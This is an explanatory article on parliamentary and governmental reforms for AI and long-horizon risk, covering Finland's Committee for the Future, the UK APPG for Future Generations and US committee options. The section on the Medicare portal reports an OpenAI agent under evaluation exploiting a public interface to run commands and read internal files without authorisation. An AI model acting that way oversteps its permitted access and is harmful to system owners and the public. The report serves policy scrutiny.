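# Reforming legislatures and governments to handle AI and long-horizon risks

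## Why legislatures and governments struggle with AI and long-horizon risks

Institutional reform for long-horizon risk aims to reorganise legislatures and governments so that they prepare better for dangers that are technical, cut across departments or arise after the next election. Proposals include new parliamentary committees, offices that assess technology for legislators, government institutes that test AI systems, expert commissions, national risk officers and legal duties to people not yet born. Several of these ideas are decades old. The US Congress ran an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, and Finland's parliament first appointed its Committee for the Future in 1993. Rapid progress in AI, which can change considerably within a single term of office, has brought these ideas back into discussion.

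A *long-horizon risk* is one whose main harm, or the main benefit of preventing it, comes after the term of those who must act. Sea-level rise is the usual example. An *extreme risk* is one of low or unknown probability whose harm would be national or global in scale, such as an engineered pandemic. The two categories overlap a great deal. A pandemic could begin next month, but it is also a long-horizon risk because the minister who pays for a vaccine stockpile this year will probably have left office before anyone needs it.

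AI is an awkward fit among long-horizon risks because some of its harms are already here. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a regularly updated record of what parliaments in 68 countries have done about AI, lists many bills on deepfakes, fraud and the protection of children. AI still belongs with the long-horizon and extreme risks because it could also be used to attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and AI systems could escape their operators' control. Nobody has an agreed probability for these outcomes, and the harm could be national or worse. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* notes that top American AI executives have called for slower development, citing among other things the threat of devastating cyber attacks by out-of-control agents. If they are right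 about the timing, "long-horizon" may be the wrong word, since the harm could arrive within one parliament. The political difficulty would remain much the same, because testing regimes and expert staff take years to build and have to be funded before the harm is visible.

### Incentives, knowledge and ownership

Three separate failures explain most of the trouble, and they call for different remedies.

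The *incentives* failure is that prevention requires sacrifices now, while its benefits come later or go unseen, because a disaster that does not happen leaves no evidence that anyone prevented it. Even officials who understood the risk perfectly would face this problem. Evidence from US disaster spending suggests that voters reward relief more than preparation. Governments also want investment during their own term. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Australia's Labor government is keen for American AI companies to invest in research and development there, even as it considers whether to regulate them further.

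Reformers often conflate two parts of the *knowledge* failure, a lack of expertise and a lack of independent advice. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that trains congressional staff, says the typical request he gets is "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. The same article counts 1,346 AI bills introduced in 48 US states in 2026 alone, and describes company-sponsored briefings taking the place of independent advice. In 2025 Meta spent $26m on lobbying and Google $16.5m, though those sums cover much besides AI, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6m between them. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many people who understand chips but has an obvious interest in the export rules it advises on, because it earns its revenue from selling chips.

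Governments also lack information. Much of what a government would need to know about an AI system (what it did in a test, what it tried to do, how often) exists only in the developer's records. Hiring engineers into a parliament doesn't give it access to those records. For that, a government needs a right to inspect, a duty on companies to report, or an institute that companies trust enough to let in.

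The *ownership* failure occurs when responsibility for a subject is divided among many bodies and none of them is responsible for some parts of it. AI touches defence, employment, copyright, health and policing, each with its own department and committee. In Canada, the Inter-Parliamentary Union records, the House of Commons committee on industry took the government's AI bill while the committee on privacy and ethics held its own study of AI and how to regulate it. In Australia, a joint committee on public accounts reported in February 2025 that departments were adopting AI inconsistently, and recommended both a government working group and a parliamentary committee dedicated to AI. Dividing the work is sometimes sensible. Bahrain's upper chamber approved an AI law in 2024 under which each minister writes the rules for their own sector, and a health ministry probably knows more about medical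 software than a central AI office would. But a risk that runs through several sectors may have no *risk owner*, meaning no named official or department answerable for preparing for it.

These failures reinforce one another, as when political incentives discourage legislators from filling gaps in their knowledge. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that voters often assume Congress is already overstaffed, so few members will argue for spending on expertise even when they know they lack it.

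### Who can do what in Washington and London

Any remedy has to pass through somebody's powers, and these differ between the two countries that supply most of the evidence.

Each chamber of the United States Congress writes its own rules and uses them to create committees and set their *jurisdiction*, the subjects on which a committee may handle bills and hold hearings. The House of Representatives adopts its rules every two years, when a new Congress meets in January. A simple majority can then add a committee without the approval of the Senate or the President, which is why Democrats about to take control of Congress were arguing in early December 2026 over whether to create one on AI. A joint committee needs the approval of both chambers. Standing committees are permanent and can usually send bills to the floor, while select committees are often temporary and often have no power over bills.

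The US Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out only what Congress has appropriated by law. A statute that sets up an agency or "authorises" a programme does not normally provide any money for it. That takes a separate appropriations act, usually every year. Both kinds of law need the approval of both chambers and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Bills that have not passed when the two-year Congress ends lapse and have to be reintroduced.

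The President directs most agencies day to day and can create an office or advisory panel by executive order, within existing law and funding. The next president can abolish it the same way. Congress steers agencies through statutes, budgets, hearings and subpoenas.

The UK system concentrates these powers in the government. The government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable, so the Commons rarely creates a new select committee against the government's wishes. Select committees hold inquiries and publish reports, and the government by convention replies within two months. Separate committees handle bills. Only ministers can propose new spending, and the Commons can refuse or reduce their requests but not increase them.

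In the UK, the Prime Minister can create, merge or close departments, and a minister can set up a unit inside a department without a new law. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, began as such a unit. A unit like this can start work within months, but a later minister can close it about as easily. A regulator with powers to compel companies needs an Act of Parliament.

Kosar argues that in parliamentary systems the civil service develops much of the policy, while Congress has to write the laws itself, with members and staff who are seldom close to the leading edge of any technical field. A shortage of experts therefore weakens the drafting of laws more directly in Washington than in Westminster, where it mainly weakens scrutiny of what ministers propose.

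### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 illustrates the shortage of facts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was evaluating an unreleased model by having it research public spending on medicine as an agent that could act on the internet by itself. On 18 June (the early morning of 19 June in Australia), the model tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, quotes OpenAI's description of what the model did there. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small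 test file on the server.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It was reviewing old runs because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a US platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News's *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after finding it. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public.

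The public heard about the breach on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to reporters in New York. It was already 24 September in Australia, which is the date on CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026). 110 days had passed by the time the parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October.

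Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at that hearing with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" had OpenAI not sent its email. The government's first account of the damage also came from the company, whose review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Services Australia checked that account against its own logs. Kwon said OpenAI was trying to work out a standard for its "voluntary actions", as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, and that it would support mandatory disclosure.

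The documents also show an ownership failure inside the government. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. On 15 September its staff confirmed the vulnerability, rated the incident low in impact, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office learned of it only on 19 September, as did the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute, which belong to different departments. That afternoon somebody in the responsible minister's office texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the institute, and suggested doing so early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

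The portal was an old system holding mostly aggregate statistics, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. Kwon told the committee that the breach was not very sophisticated, and ordinary security monitoring might have caught it without any special understanding of AI. The case is therefore rather weak evidence that governments lack expertise, though it is good evidence that they depend on companies for facts.

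The breach also bears on incentives, because embarrassment seems to have moved ministers faster than a committee report did. A Senate committee recommended legislation on high-risk uses of AI in November 2024. Two years later, with the breach in the headlines, the government announced plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It intends to legislate in 2027. The breach does not explain all of the government's action, since ministers had already promised an AI office earlier in 2026.

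### Legislative time and the pace of AI

Legislatures are slow at most things, and often for good reason. AI makes the slowness more expensive. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, for tasks that a system completes half the time. A two-year Congress lasts 24 months:

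24 ÷ 4 = 6 doublings, and 2⁶ = 64.

If the best AI systems could handle one-hour tasks when members took office, they would handle 64-hour tasks, about eight working days of work, by the end of the members' terms.

This extrapolates a trend, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over a two-year Congress, task length would grow by a factor of about 11 if it doubled every seven months and 256 if it doubled every three. Doubling every four months over a five-year UK Parliament would give a factor of 32,768, turning a one-hour task into about sixteen years of full-time work. No one has evidence for growth on that scale. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, also said in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure above 16 hours, a level the strongest models had already reached. And the danger a system poses, like the difficulty of legislating for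 it, does not rise in strict proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

Even the low figure is a problem given how long laws take to pass. Canada's government introduced its AI bill in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, and the bill lapsed in committee when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved a comprehensive AI bill from 2023 in December 2024, and the lower house set up a special committee to consider it in May 2025. If a bill fixes technical details at the start of such a process, they will probably be out of date by the end. This is a reason to have permanent bodies that keep learning between laws and to let regulators update the details, although delegating them means the legislature gives up some control.

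The main types of reform line up with the three failures roughly as follows.

| Reform | Failure it targets | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary committees and groups for the future | Incentives | Gives some legislators a continuing reason to look past the next election |
| Dedicated AI committee | Ownership, and some knowledge | Puts the subject in one place, with members and staff who specialise |
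| Technology assessment offices and technical staff | Knowledge (expertise) | Supplies analysis that does not come from companies |
| Government AI institutes, scientific panels and expert commissions | Knowledge (expertise and, where they have access, facts) | Tests systems or gathers evidence for those who decide |
| Risk registers and chief risk officers | Ownership | Lists the risks and names who must prepare for each |
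| Duties to future generations | Incentives | Attaches a legal or public cost to ignoring later harm |

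## Parliamentary committees and groups for the future

A committee for the future gives legislators regular work on questions that will outlast their term. Its members usually study long-term trends, examine what the government is doing about them, and leave ordinary bills to other committees. Supporters hope this weekly work will lead MPs to consider the long term in their other duties too, and to be influenced a little less by the next election.

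Finland's parliament set up the first committee for the future. Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, counted eight parliaments with such a committee, and two more with research institutes that involve MPs in similar work. Aceituno (2025), in *Parliamentary Committees for the Future*, put the number of committees and equivalent bodies at 14 or more, although she listed a British group as active sixteen months after it had lost its registration.

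### How Finland's committee works

Two MPs with academic backgrounds pushed for a parliamentary body on the future. Martti Tiuri, a professor at the Helsinki University of Technology, thought that MPs were too busy to keep up with science. Eero Paloheimo, an ecologist who had written about the future for decades, entered parliament to curb its short-termism. According to Koskimaa and Raunio's *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (2023), Paloheimo collected signatures from 167 of the 200 MPs for a motion to create the body. Senior officials and politicians in the parliament objected that existing committees could do this work, and that a committee covering every subject could interfere with the work of the others.

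Paloheimo's motion, tabled in June 1992, asked that the constitution require every government to report on long-term challenges. Parliament accepted this only as a resolution, which is weaker than a constitutional requirement. The government produced its first report in 1993, during the recession that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, and parliament created a temporary committee to respond to it. In 2000 MPs made the committee permanent, against the advice of their own Constitutional Law Committee.

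The committee has 17 members, the normal size in Finland, and the parties share the seats in proportion to their strength in parliament. The Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page identifies the Prime Minister as the committee's counterpart in the cabinet, which suits a remit that belongs to no single ministry. Members meet twice a week behind closed doors, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. The privacy makes it easier for them to explore where they agree.

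The committee's main formal task is an exchange with the government, which takes place once in each four-year term:

1. The Prime Minister picks a theme for the Government Report on the Future. The committee can influence the choice through its regular contact with the Prime Minister's Office.
2. The Prime Minister's Office submits the finished report to parliament.
3. The committee reviews the report and consults outside experts, especially academics.
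4. The committee drafts parliament's reply, which can raise subjects that the government left out and can include binding resolutions.

A report of this kind never leads to a vote of confidence, so a government can be fairly frank in it without risking its survival. The exchange has had some effect on how ministries work. In its reply to Juha Sipilä's government (2015–2019), the committee asked for ministries to have a larger part in preparing the government's report. Ministries also publish reviews of the main future problems in their fields before each election, hoping to influence the coalition talks that settle the next government's programme.

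Members spend much of their time on projects they choose themselves. The resulting reports can run to more than 100 pages and cover subjects from nanotechnology to municipal democracy. They rarely make explicit political recommendations. In April 2021 the committee invited two characters generated by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to a meeting to discuss the United Nations' 2030 Agenda.

Ordinary bills go to other committees. The committee can send those committees statements on long-term questions, but it "does not usually discuss legislative resolutions", according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* (2018), a collection of the committee's reports. The reason given in the EPTA table is that the committee would lose its character as a parliamentary think tank if it did routine legal work.

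### How a committee might influence policy

Koskimaa and Raunio looked for ways that *foresight*, the organised study of possible futures, could pass from a parliament into policy. Their article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* draws on official documents and 18 interviews, conducted between 2019 and 2021, with senior civil servants and people who had served on or worked for the committee. They describe three mechanisms but do not try to measure how much effect each has.

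A parliamentary committee brings more people into foresight work and helps keep them involved. When a government runs foresight alone, it tends to hear from the same institutes and companies, on topics that suit its own programme. A committee adds opposition MPs, along with researchers and campaigners who would rather not take a party's side. It also gives the work some continuity. One interviewee contrasted Finland with Sweden, where incoming governments usually stopped their predecessors' foresight projects and spent the money on something else.

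A committee can also hold the government to account for its long-term plans. Finnish ministers have to set out their long-term thinking in public at least once a term, and MPs who have spent years on the subject then examine it. Without that obligation, foresight can easily become something a few officials do in private, in which even the cabinet takes little interest.

The remaining mechanism is public participation, which may make long-term policy more legitimate. In 2013 the Finnish committee used an online platform to collect citizens' ideas for a law on off-road traffic, and it later combined online participation with expert hearings for a report on the future of the welfare state. The committee also works regularly with schools and youth organisations, whereas ordinary committees show little interest in reaching the public. But few Finns seem to know about the committee, which limits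 how much legitimacy it can add.

These accounts of how influence could work are plausible, but they come mostly from people with some stake in the committee. Koskimaa and Raunio judge its direct effects on policy to be "selective at best". Their interviewees pointed out that two former members, Jyrki Katainen and Sipilä, became prime minister and took themes from the committee into government. The committee may have influenced them, or parties may have given seats on it to promising politicians who would have risen anyway and might have governed in much the same way.

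The one good quantitative test is Hanretty and Koskimaa's *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?* (2025), which measured how much the same Finnish MPs talked about the future in plenary debates before, during and after their time on the committee. Comparing MPs with themselves matters because those who join may already have been more interested in the future. Membership added roughly one future-focused sentence for every 300 spoken in plenary.

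The effect is statistically significant but small. Speeches are only a proxy for what the committee is supposed to change, and if it mainly influences ministries, plenary debates would not show most of its effect. Still, the result counts against the hope that two meetings a week will do much to make the members themselves less focused on the next election.

### The price of influence

A committee for the future might do more if it had more power, but *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* argues that committees with a strong political role tend not to last long. Established committees see a body that can take up any subject as a rival. Germany's Bundestag twice considered and rejected a full committee of this kind because existing committees feared a "supercommittee" that could override them. The Finnish committee ranks low among its peers, brings the parliament a good international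 reputation and interferes very little with bills.

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, reached a similar view after comparing institutions in six countries. They thought Finland's committee had survived because it had meaningful power but not enough to provoke a serious challenge. Hungary's commissioner for future generations, who could call for a halt to environmentally damaging activity, lost most of those powers within about four years of the office's creation in 2008. Jones and colleagues view the Finnish committee's results more favourably than Koskimaa and Raunio do, and write that governments have tended to adopt its responses to government reports.

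The trade-off is credible, but the 2023 comparison covers only ten existing bodies and three short-lived ones. Finland also had other advantages, including a society for futures studies from 1980 and support for the idea from a large majority of MPs before the committee existed. The committee's weakness may have helped it survive, but may not have been the main reason.

Chile is a partial counterexample. Its Senate created a committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation in 2012, and in 2025 the committee was still active and hosted a world summit of similar bodies in Santiago. Aceituno writes that several emerging topics in a field that includes brain data protection have already entered Chilean legislation through the committee. If so, a committee for the future can help to make law and still last for more than a decade. But her post names no particular law, so it is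 hard to judge how much the committee contributed or whether others would have legislated without it. Chile has also put more effort into engaging the public. Raunio, in *How to make parliaments more influential in policymaking*, cites Congreso Futuro, Chile's public conference on science and the future, as a way of setting the agenda and involving citizens.

### The APPG for Future Generations

Jones and colleagues proposed that UK parliamentarians first form an all-party parliamentary group on future generations, while research institutes and think tanks set up an expert panel to advise on policy. Parliament would create a formal select committee once the idea had enough political support. An all-party group has official recognition but no powers or public funding, so it can begin without the government's consent but depends on whoever is willing to pay for its secretariat.

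Cambridge students founded the group in October 2017, following an early version of that proposal. They had support from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. Volunteers ran the group for the first year and a half. Sam Hilton, who later worked as its secretariat, wrote its history as weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. He had a background in the civil service and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. His colleague Caroline Baylon had a background in defence and think tanks. They started with about £30,000.

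When new organisers took over the APPG for Future Generations in March 2019, it had 23 members and held events about every three months, which few parliamentarians attended. Membership rose to 100 by January 2021 and 108 by that June, but these figures overstate the group's strength. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, put median attendance at 13 parliamentarians and counted seven MPs as highly engaged.

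The group's clearest success came early. Lord Rees, the astronomer, asked the House of Lords to set up an inquiry into how the UK assesses and plans for risks. The secretariat helped him, and 16 other members of the group supported the request. The Lords agreed in 2020, creating one of only three special inquiry committees that year. According to the first impact report from the APPG for Future Generations, the committee would have a clerk and a cross-party panel of peers, and could demand evidence from the government. It would report after one year, and ministers would reply. Hilton, who was finishing the impact report when the news arrived, said it moved the group from "having almost no impact" to "having some impact".

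The secretariat was cheap to run. It cost about £38,000 for the 15 months to May 2020 and about £63,500 for the next 13 months, when it employed the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. Hilton and Baylon could both have earned more elsewhere. By the first report's estimate, the work done for £38,000 would have cost about £80,000 at their market rates.

The group cost little to run and was constantly short of money. Hilton tried and failed to raise funds for more policy research, then took another job in February 2021 and cut his time with the group to a day a week. Natasha Brian, a junior colleague, did most of the work until she resigned in March 2022. Baylon took over and was working full time by the end of that year. Under her, the group moved towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning, and Hilton thinks effective altruism funders may for a while have paid for work that did not closely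 match their interests.

In early 2024, Baylon went to the United States to care for her family in an emergency. The group had no money to hire a replacement, and without a secretariat it ceased to exist. It lost its registration in March 2024. Baylon began to revive it in mid-2025, and it registered again and resumed events that November.

The group has also never published its largest research project, an inquiry into long-term policymaking. The secretariat spent about a fifth of its first 15 months on the inquiry, not counting the events, and over time took evidence from former heads of the civil service and the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, described a plan to get the inquiry's proposals into party manifestos before the 2024 general election, but the group no longer existed by then.

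### The Liaison Committee's proposal

The collapse came just before the select committee that Jones and colleagues had wanted received serious support in the Commons. The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, spent a year on an inquiry into strategic thinking in government. It published *Promoting national strategy* on 29 May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for the election.

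In a press release, *Urgent reform of Whitehall culture required to improve strategic decision making* (2024), the Liaison Committee recommends that each new government set out a national strategy with five or six priorities and report on it to Parliament every year. It also proposes a new national school to train civil servants in strategy, with a programme for MPs. A Committee for the Future would question ministers and officials about the strategy, with explicit attention to future generations. This role is more demanding than that of the Finnish committee, which sees its job mainly as dialogue.

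The new Parliament's Liaison Committee was still waiting for an answer in December 2024, when its chair wrote to the Prime Minister. The government published its reply in April 2025, ten months after the report, accepting much of the advice about strategy but declining to create the committee. Beyond the Vote's *Promoting national strategy* (2025) quotes Keir Starmer as writing that existing select committees already "have an established role in scrutinising the strategic priorities of relevant departments".

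That is a better answer to concerns about coverage than to concerns about incentives. Local Government Lawyer's *MPs set out recommendations on improving select committee scrutiny* reports that the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the inquiry that MPs with an election in mind have a strong incentive to investigate specific issues such as the collapse of a company. A departmental committee may be entitled to examine a risk thirty years away and still never do so. It is uncertain whether a new committee would act differently, given how little the Finnish one seems to have changed its members.

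Sir Bernard Jenkin, who had chaired the inquiry, called the refusal disappointing and predicted that the idea "will not go away", according to Wired-Gov's *Government Response welcomed by former and current Liaison Committee chairs* (2025). Campaigners were still pressing for it a year later, when the School of International Futures claimed in *Why long term national strategy is mission critical for British democracy* (2026) that momentum was growing. But momentum among campaigners may achieve little until ministers change their minds.

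The informal group was supposed to build support for this change, but it was absent when the Liaison Committee made its recommendation and when the government rejected it. A functioning group could have organised its members to argue for the committee during the ten months ministers took to reply, though this might not have changed the outcome.

### Scoring the group's impact

Advocacy groups often report meetings and press mentions as if they were results. Hilton and his colleagues tried to improve on this by scoring policy changes, and in December 2025 weeatquince checked how well those scores had held up.

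The method gives each change three scores. *Impact* is low, medium or high, depending on how far the change advances the organisation's long-term goals. *Attribution* is the organisation's percentage share of the meaningful outside work on the change. The *counterfactual share* is the chance that the change would not have happened without the organisation's contribution.

| Policy change | Impact, 2021 → 2025 | Attribution, 2021 → 2025 | Counterfactual share, 2021 → 2025 |
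|---|---|---|---|
| UK government's commitment to review how it assesses risk | High → medium | 85% → 50% | 67% → 67% |
| Scottish Government's plan for a future generations commissioner | Medium → low | 95% → 45% | 95% → 95% |

The comparison in the top row is not exact, because the 2025 scores also cover the creation of the Lords committee. Hilton put a question mark after "medium" because much of the government's work on risk is secret. He lowered the Scottish rating because there was still no commissioner. Attribution fell in both cases because other organisations had continued to press for change. One was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank that worked to get the government to adopt the recommendations on risk.

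Attribution scores for one change have to add up to 100%, since they divide a fixed amount of work. Counterfactual shares do not. On the revised figures for Scotland, other organisations did 55% of the work. Suppose that a single organisation did all of it, and that the change was just as unlikely without that organisation as without the APPG. Then both could claim a counterfactual share of 95%:

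attribution: 45% + 55% = 100%

counterfactual share: 95% + 95% = 190%

Neither would be exaggerating, because the change needed both. In Hilton's own example, ten organisations each take one necessary step, so each can claim 100% and the total is 1,000%. The total can also be too low. If two groups campaign for the same law and either alone would have been enough, each group's counterfactual share is zero, even if the law would have failed without any campaign.

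The counterfactual share is the more useful percentage for a donor deciding whether to fund one group while the others carry on as before. But a donor who adds up the counterfactual shares of everyone it funds will count the same success several times. Attribution avoids this, but it measures effort, so a group that did half the work gets half the credit even if the change would have happened anyway.

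The apparent cost per success also depends on what is counted. Brian and Hilton claimed one major policy success for roughly every £35,000. The two reports cover three successes and £101,500 of spending, or about £33,800 per success. The 2025 review counted the Lords committee and the risk assessment commitment as one medium impact and downgraded Scotland to a low one. By that count, the same spending produced two results at about £50,750 each, and other organisations did at least half of the work on both.

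All these figures come from the people whose work they measure, and the 2021 report was written partly to show funders what their money had achieved. Brian and Hilton had some evidence on risk assessment, including a November 2020 email from Cabinet Office staff promising a review and a letter of thanks from the Deputy National Security Adviser. Both suggest that officials took the work seriously, but neither shows what officials would have done without it. Brian and Hilton put the chance that the change would have happened anyway at 33%, up from the less than 10% they would have given earlier, because they had succeeded so easily that they suspected the government was already planning something similar.

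The original Scottish score looks harder to defend. The report claimed 95% of the credit, but also blamed other charities for replacing "Future Generations" with "Sustainable Development" in the title of the proposed bill. If those charities had enough influence to rename the bill, they had presumably done more than 5% of the work on it. The 2025 review corrected the attribution but left the counterfactual share at 95%. That share may still be right for the promise in 2021, but it needs a new estimate for what remained of the promise by 2025, after years of pressure from others.

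Hilton was leaving the project when he published the review, and he had less to gain from high scores than in 2021. The downward revisions make his account more believable. An outside evaluator could have gone further by interviewing the officials involved and asking rival organisations to score the same changes. If the organisations' claimed shares of the credit for a change added up to 300%, donors would have reason to doubt all of the claims.

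### Talk without power

An obvious objection to these bodies is that without power over bills or budgets, they can only talk. Much of the evidence supports this. The Finnish committee has had a clearer effect on how the government studies the future than on any particular policy. In the UK, weeatquince found that five years on, risk assessment had improved, but there was no public change to the spending rules that would support long-term resilience, and the new head of resilience had no statutory powers.

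Parliamentary groups seem to achieve more when the government has to respond to them. The Lords committee had no say over bills or spending, but it could demand evidence and expect a formal reply, and the government responded positively to many of its suggestions. The APPG had no such powers, and its best result was helping to create a body that did. Its first report cites a 2013 study by Benton and Russell, which estimated that governments implement about 40% of select committee recommendations. Ministers will have already intended to do some of these things, but even a much lower figure would mean that committees have some effect.

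Giving a committee for the future its own bills would answer the objection more directly, and Chile's experience suggests this might be possible. In most parliaments, it would also turn the established committees against the new one, as happened in Germany. A permanent select committee with the ordinary British powers would be easier to defend. The Lords inquiry had only a year, so other organisations had to find out what ministers did with its recommendations and press them to do more. A permanent committee could call the same ministers back every year, which is a better reason to create one than the hope that its members will start to think differently.

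## A dedicated committee on AI

A committee on AI would have a narrower subject than a committee for the future, and its work would be more urgent. Its members could question companies about incidents like the Medicare breach and, if they had the power, write the first US law on the safety of AI models. By early December 2026, several Democrats in Congress wanted such a committee but disagreed about what kind. Some of the incoming leaders of existing committees did not want one.

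### The design choices

A select committee in the House of Representatives is the easiest version to create. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. Democrats can therefore add a committee to the rules in January without any Republican votes. Members bargain over select committees, chairs and committee seats in the weeks before then, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

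Creating a committee is harder in the Senate. A select committee requires a resolution, which, like most bills, can need 60 votes to end debate. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans, which is a practical reason to propose a bipartisan committee. A joint committee faces the same obstacle because it also needs the Senate's approval. A standing committee would be harder still, because the Senate's permanent rules list such committees and their subjects, and ending debate on a change to those rules normally takes two-thirds of the senators voting.

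Members of a committee without power over bills can still draft one, but they usually need a standing committee to take it up before it reaches the floor. The House could give a new committee power over AI bills without taking them away from existing committees, since the Speaker can refer one bill to several committees. But each extra committee is another place where the bill can stall.

The power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, matters more for AI than for most subjects because so much of the evidence is in developers' records. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) notes that a committee's chair usually holds this power. But members have to know roughly what to ask for. Before OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its old runs, no committee would have known to demand the records of that evaluation. Subpoenas help investigate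 a known incident, but they are a poor substitute for a law requiring companies to report incidents.

Staffing depends partly on how long the committee will last. House select committees lapse with each Congress unless the next majority renews them, and an engineer with other offers may not want a job that could end in two years. But the chairs of existing committees are more likely to accept a temporary rival than a permanent one.

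### Three precedents

Congress has tried several of these combinations before. All three committees below had their own staff.

| | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis | House select committee on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1946–1977 | 2019–2023 | Since 2023 |
| Created by | Statute | House vote | House vote |
| Power over bills | Yes, in both chambers | No | No |
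| Subpoena | Yes | No power of its own | Yes |
| Expiry date | None | End of each Congress, unless renewed | End of each Congress, unless renewed |

The atomic energy committee most closely matches what the most ambitious reformers want. Congress created it after the Second World War to deal with a technology that was new, dangerous and mostly secret. It had nine members from each chamber and handled all bills on atomic energy. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". This duty was in some ways stronger than a subpoena, because the agency had to volunteer information that members might not have known to request.

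The committee's members also wanted nuclear power to succeed, and by the 1970s critics thought they had become too close to the agency and the industry to supervise either properly. In January 1977 the House used its new rules to take away the committee's power over bills and divide it among other committees. Congress abolished the committee later that year. Democrats could create an AI committee the same way, by changing the House rules in January, and a later majority could weaken it by changing them again.

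The climate committee had much less power. Campaigners had wanted it to write legislation, but Frank Pallone, who was about to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, argued in late 2018 that existing committees could do the work. The House created a committee that could only investigate and recommend. In June 2020 its Democratic majority published a plan with hundreds of recommendations. Republicans let the committee lapse when they took control of the House in January 2023.

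That same month they created the China committee, with the support of many Democrats. Its record suggests that a select committee can influence legislation without formal power over it. In March 2024 its chair, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously two days later. The House passed it within eight days of its introduction, and a version became law in April.

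This was unusually fast, and it depended on conditions that an AI committee might not have. The leaders of both parties on the select committee agreed on the text, and the standing committee wanted the bill too. The China committee has since held a hearing on AI, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, June 2025), whose subtitle, "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", suggests that its main concern was competition with China. A committee devoted to AI would presumably spend more time on what American companies were doing.

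### The Senate roadmap and the House task force

Congress first tried to coordinate its work on AI through temporary groups with no power over bills. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a working group with one other Democrat and two Republicans. They held closed forums with technology executives, researchers and campaigners, and published a roadmap in May 2024.

The Senate AI Working Group's best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, reaching that level as soon as possible. Some news reports have since described the $32 billion as a three-year total, but three years at the recommended level would cost at least $96 billion. The group could only encourage the Senate Appropriations Committee to find the money. For the 2025 financial year, Congress mostly extended the previous year's spending.

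The House set up its own task force in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The task force published a report with 89 recommendations that December. In Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation called it "a significant milestone". But some of its recommendations asked for very little. For example, one listed in the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) was for Congress to continue monitoring AI's effects on industries and the country.

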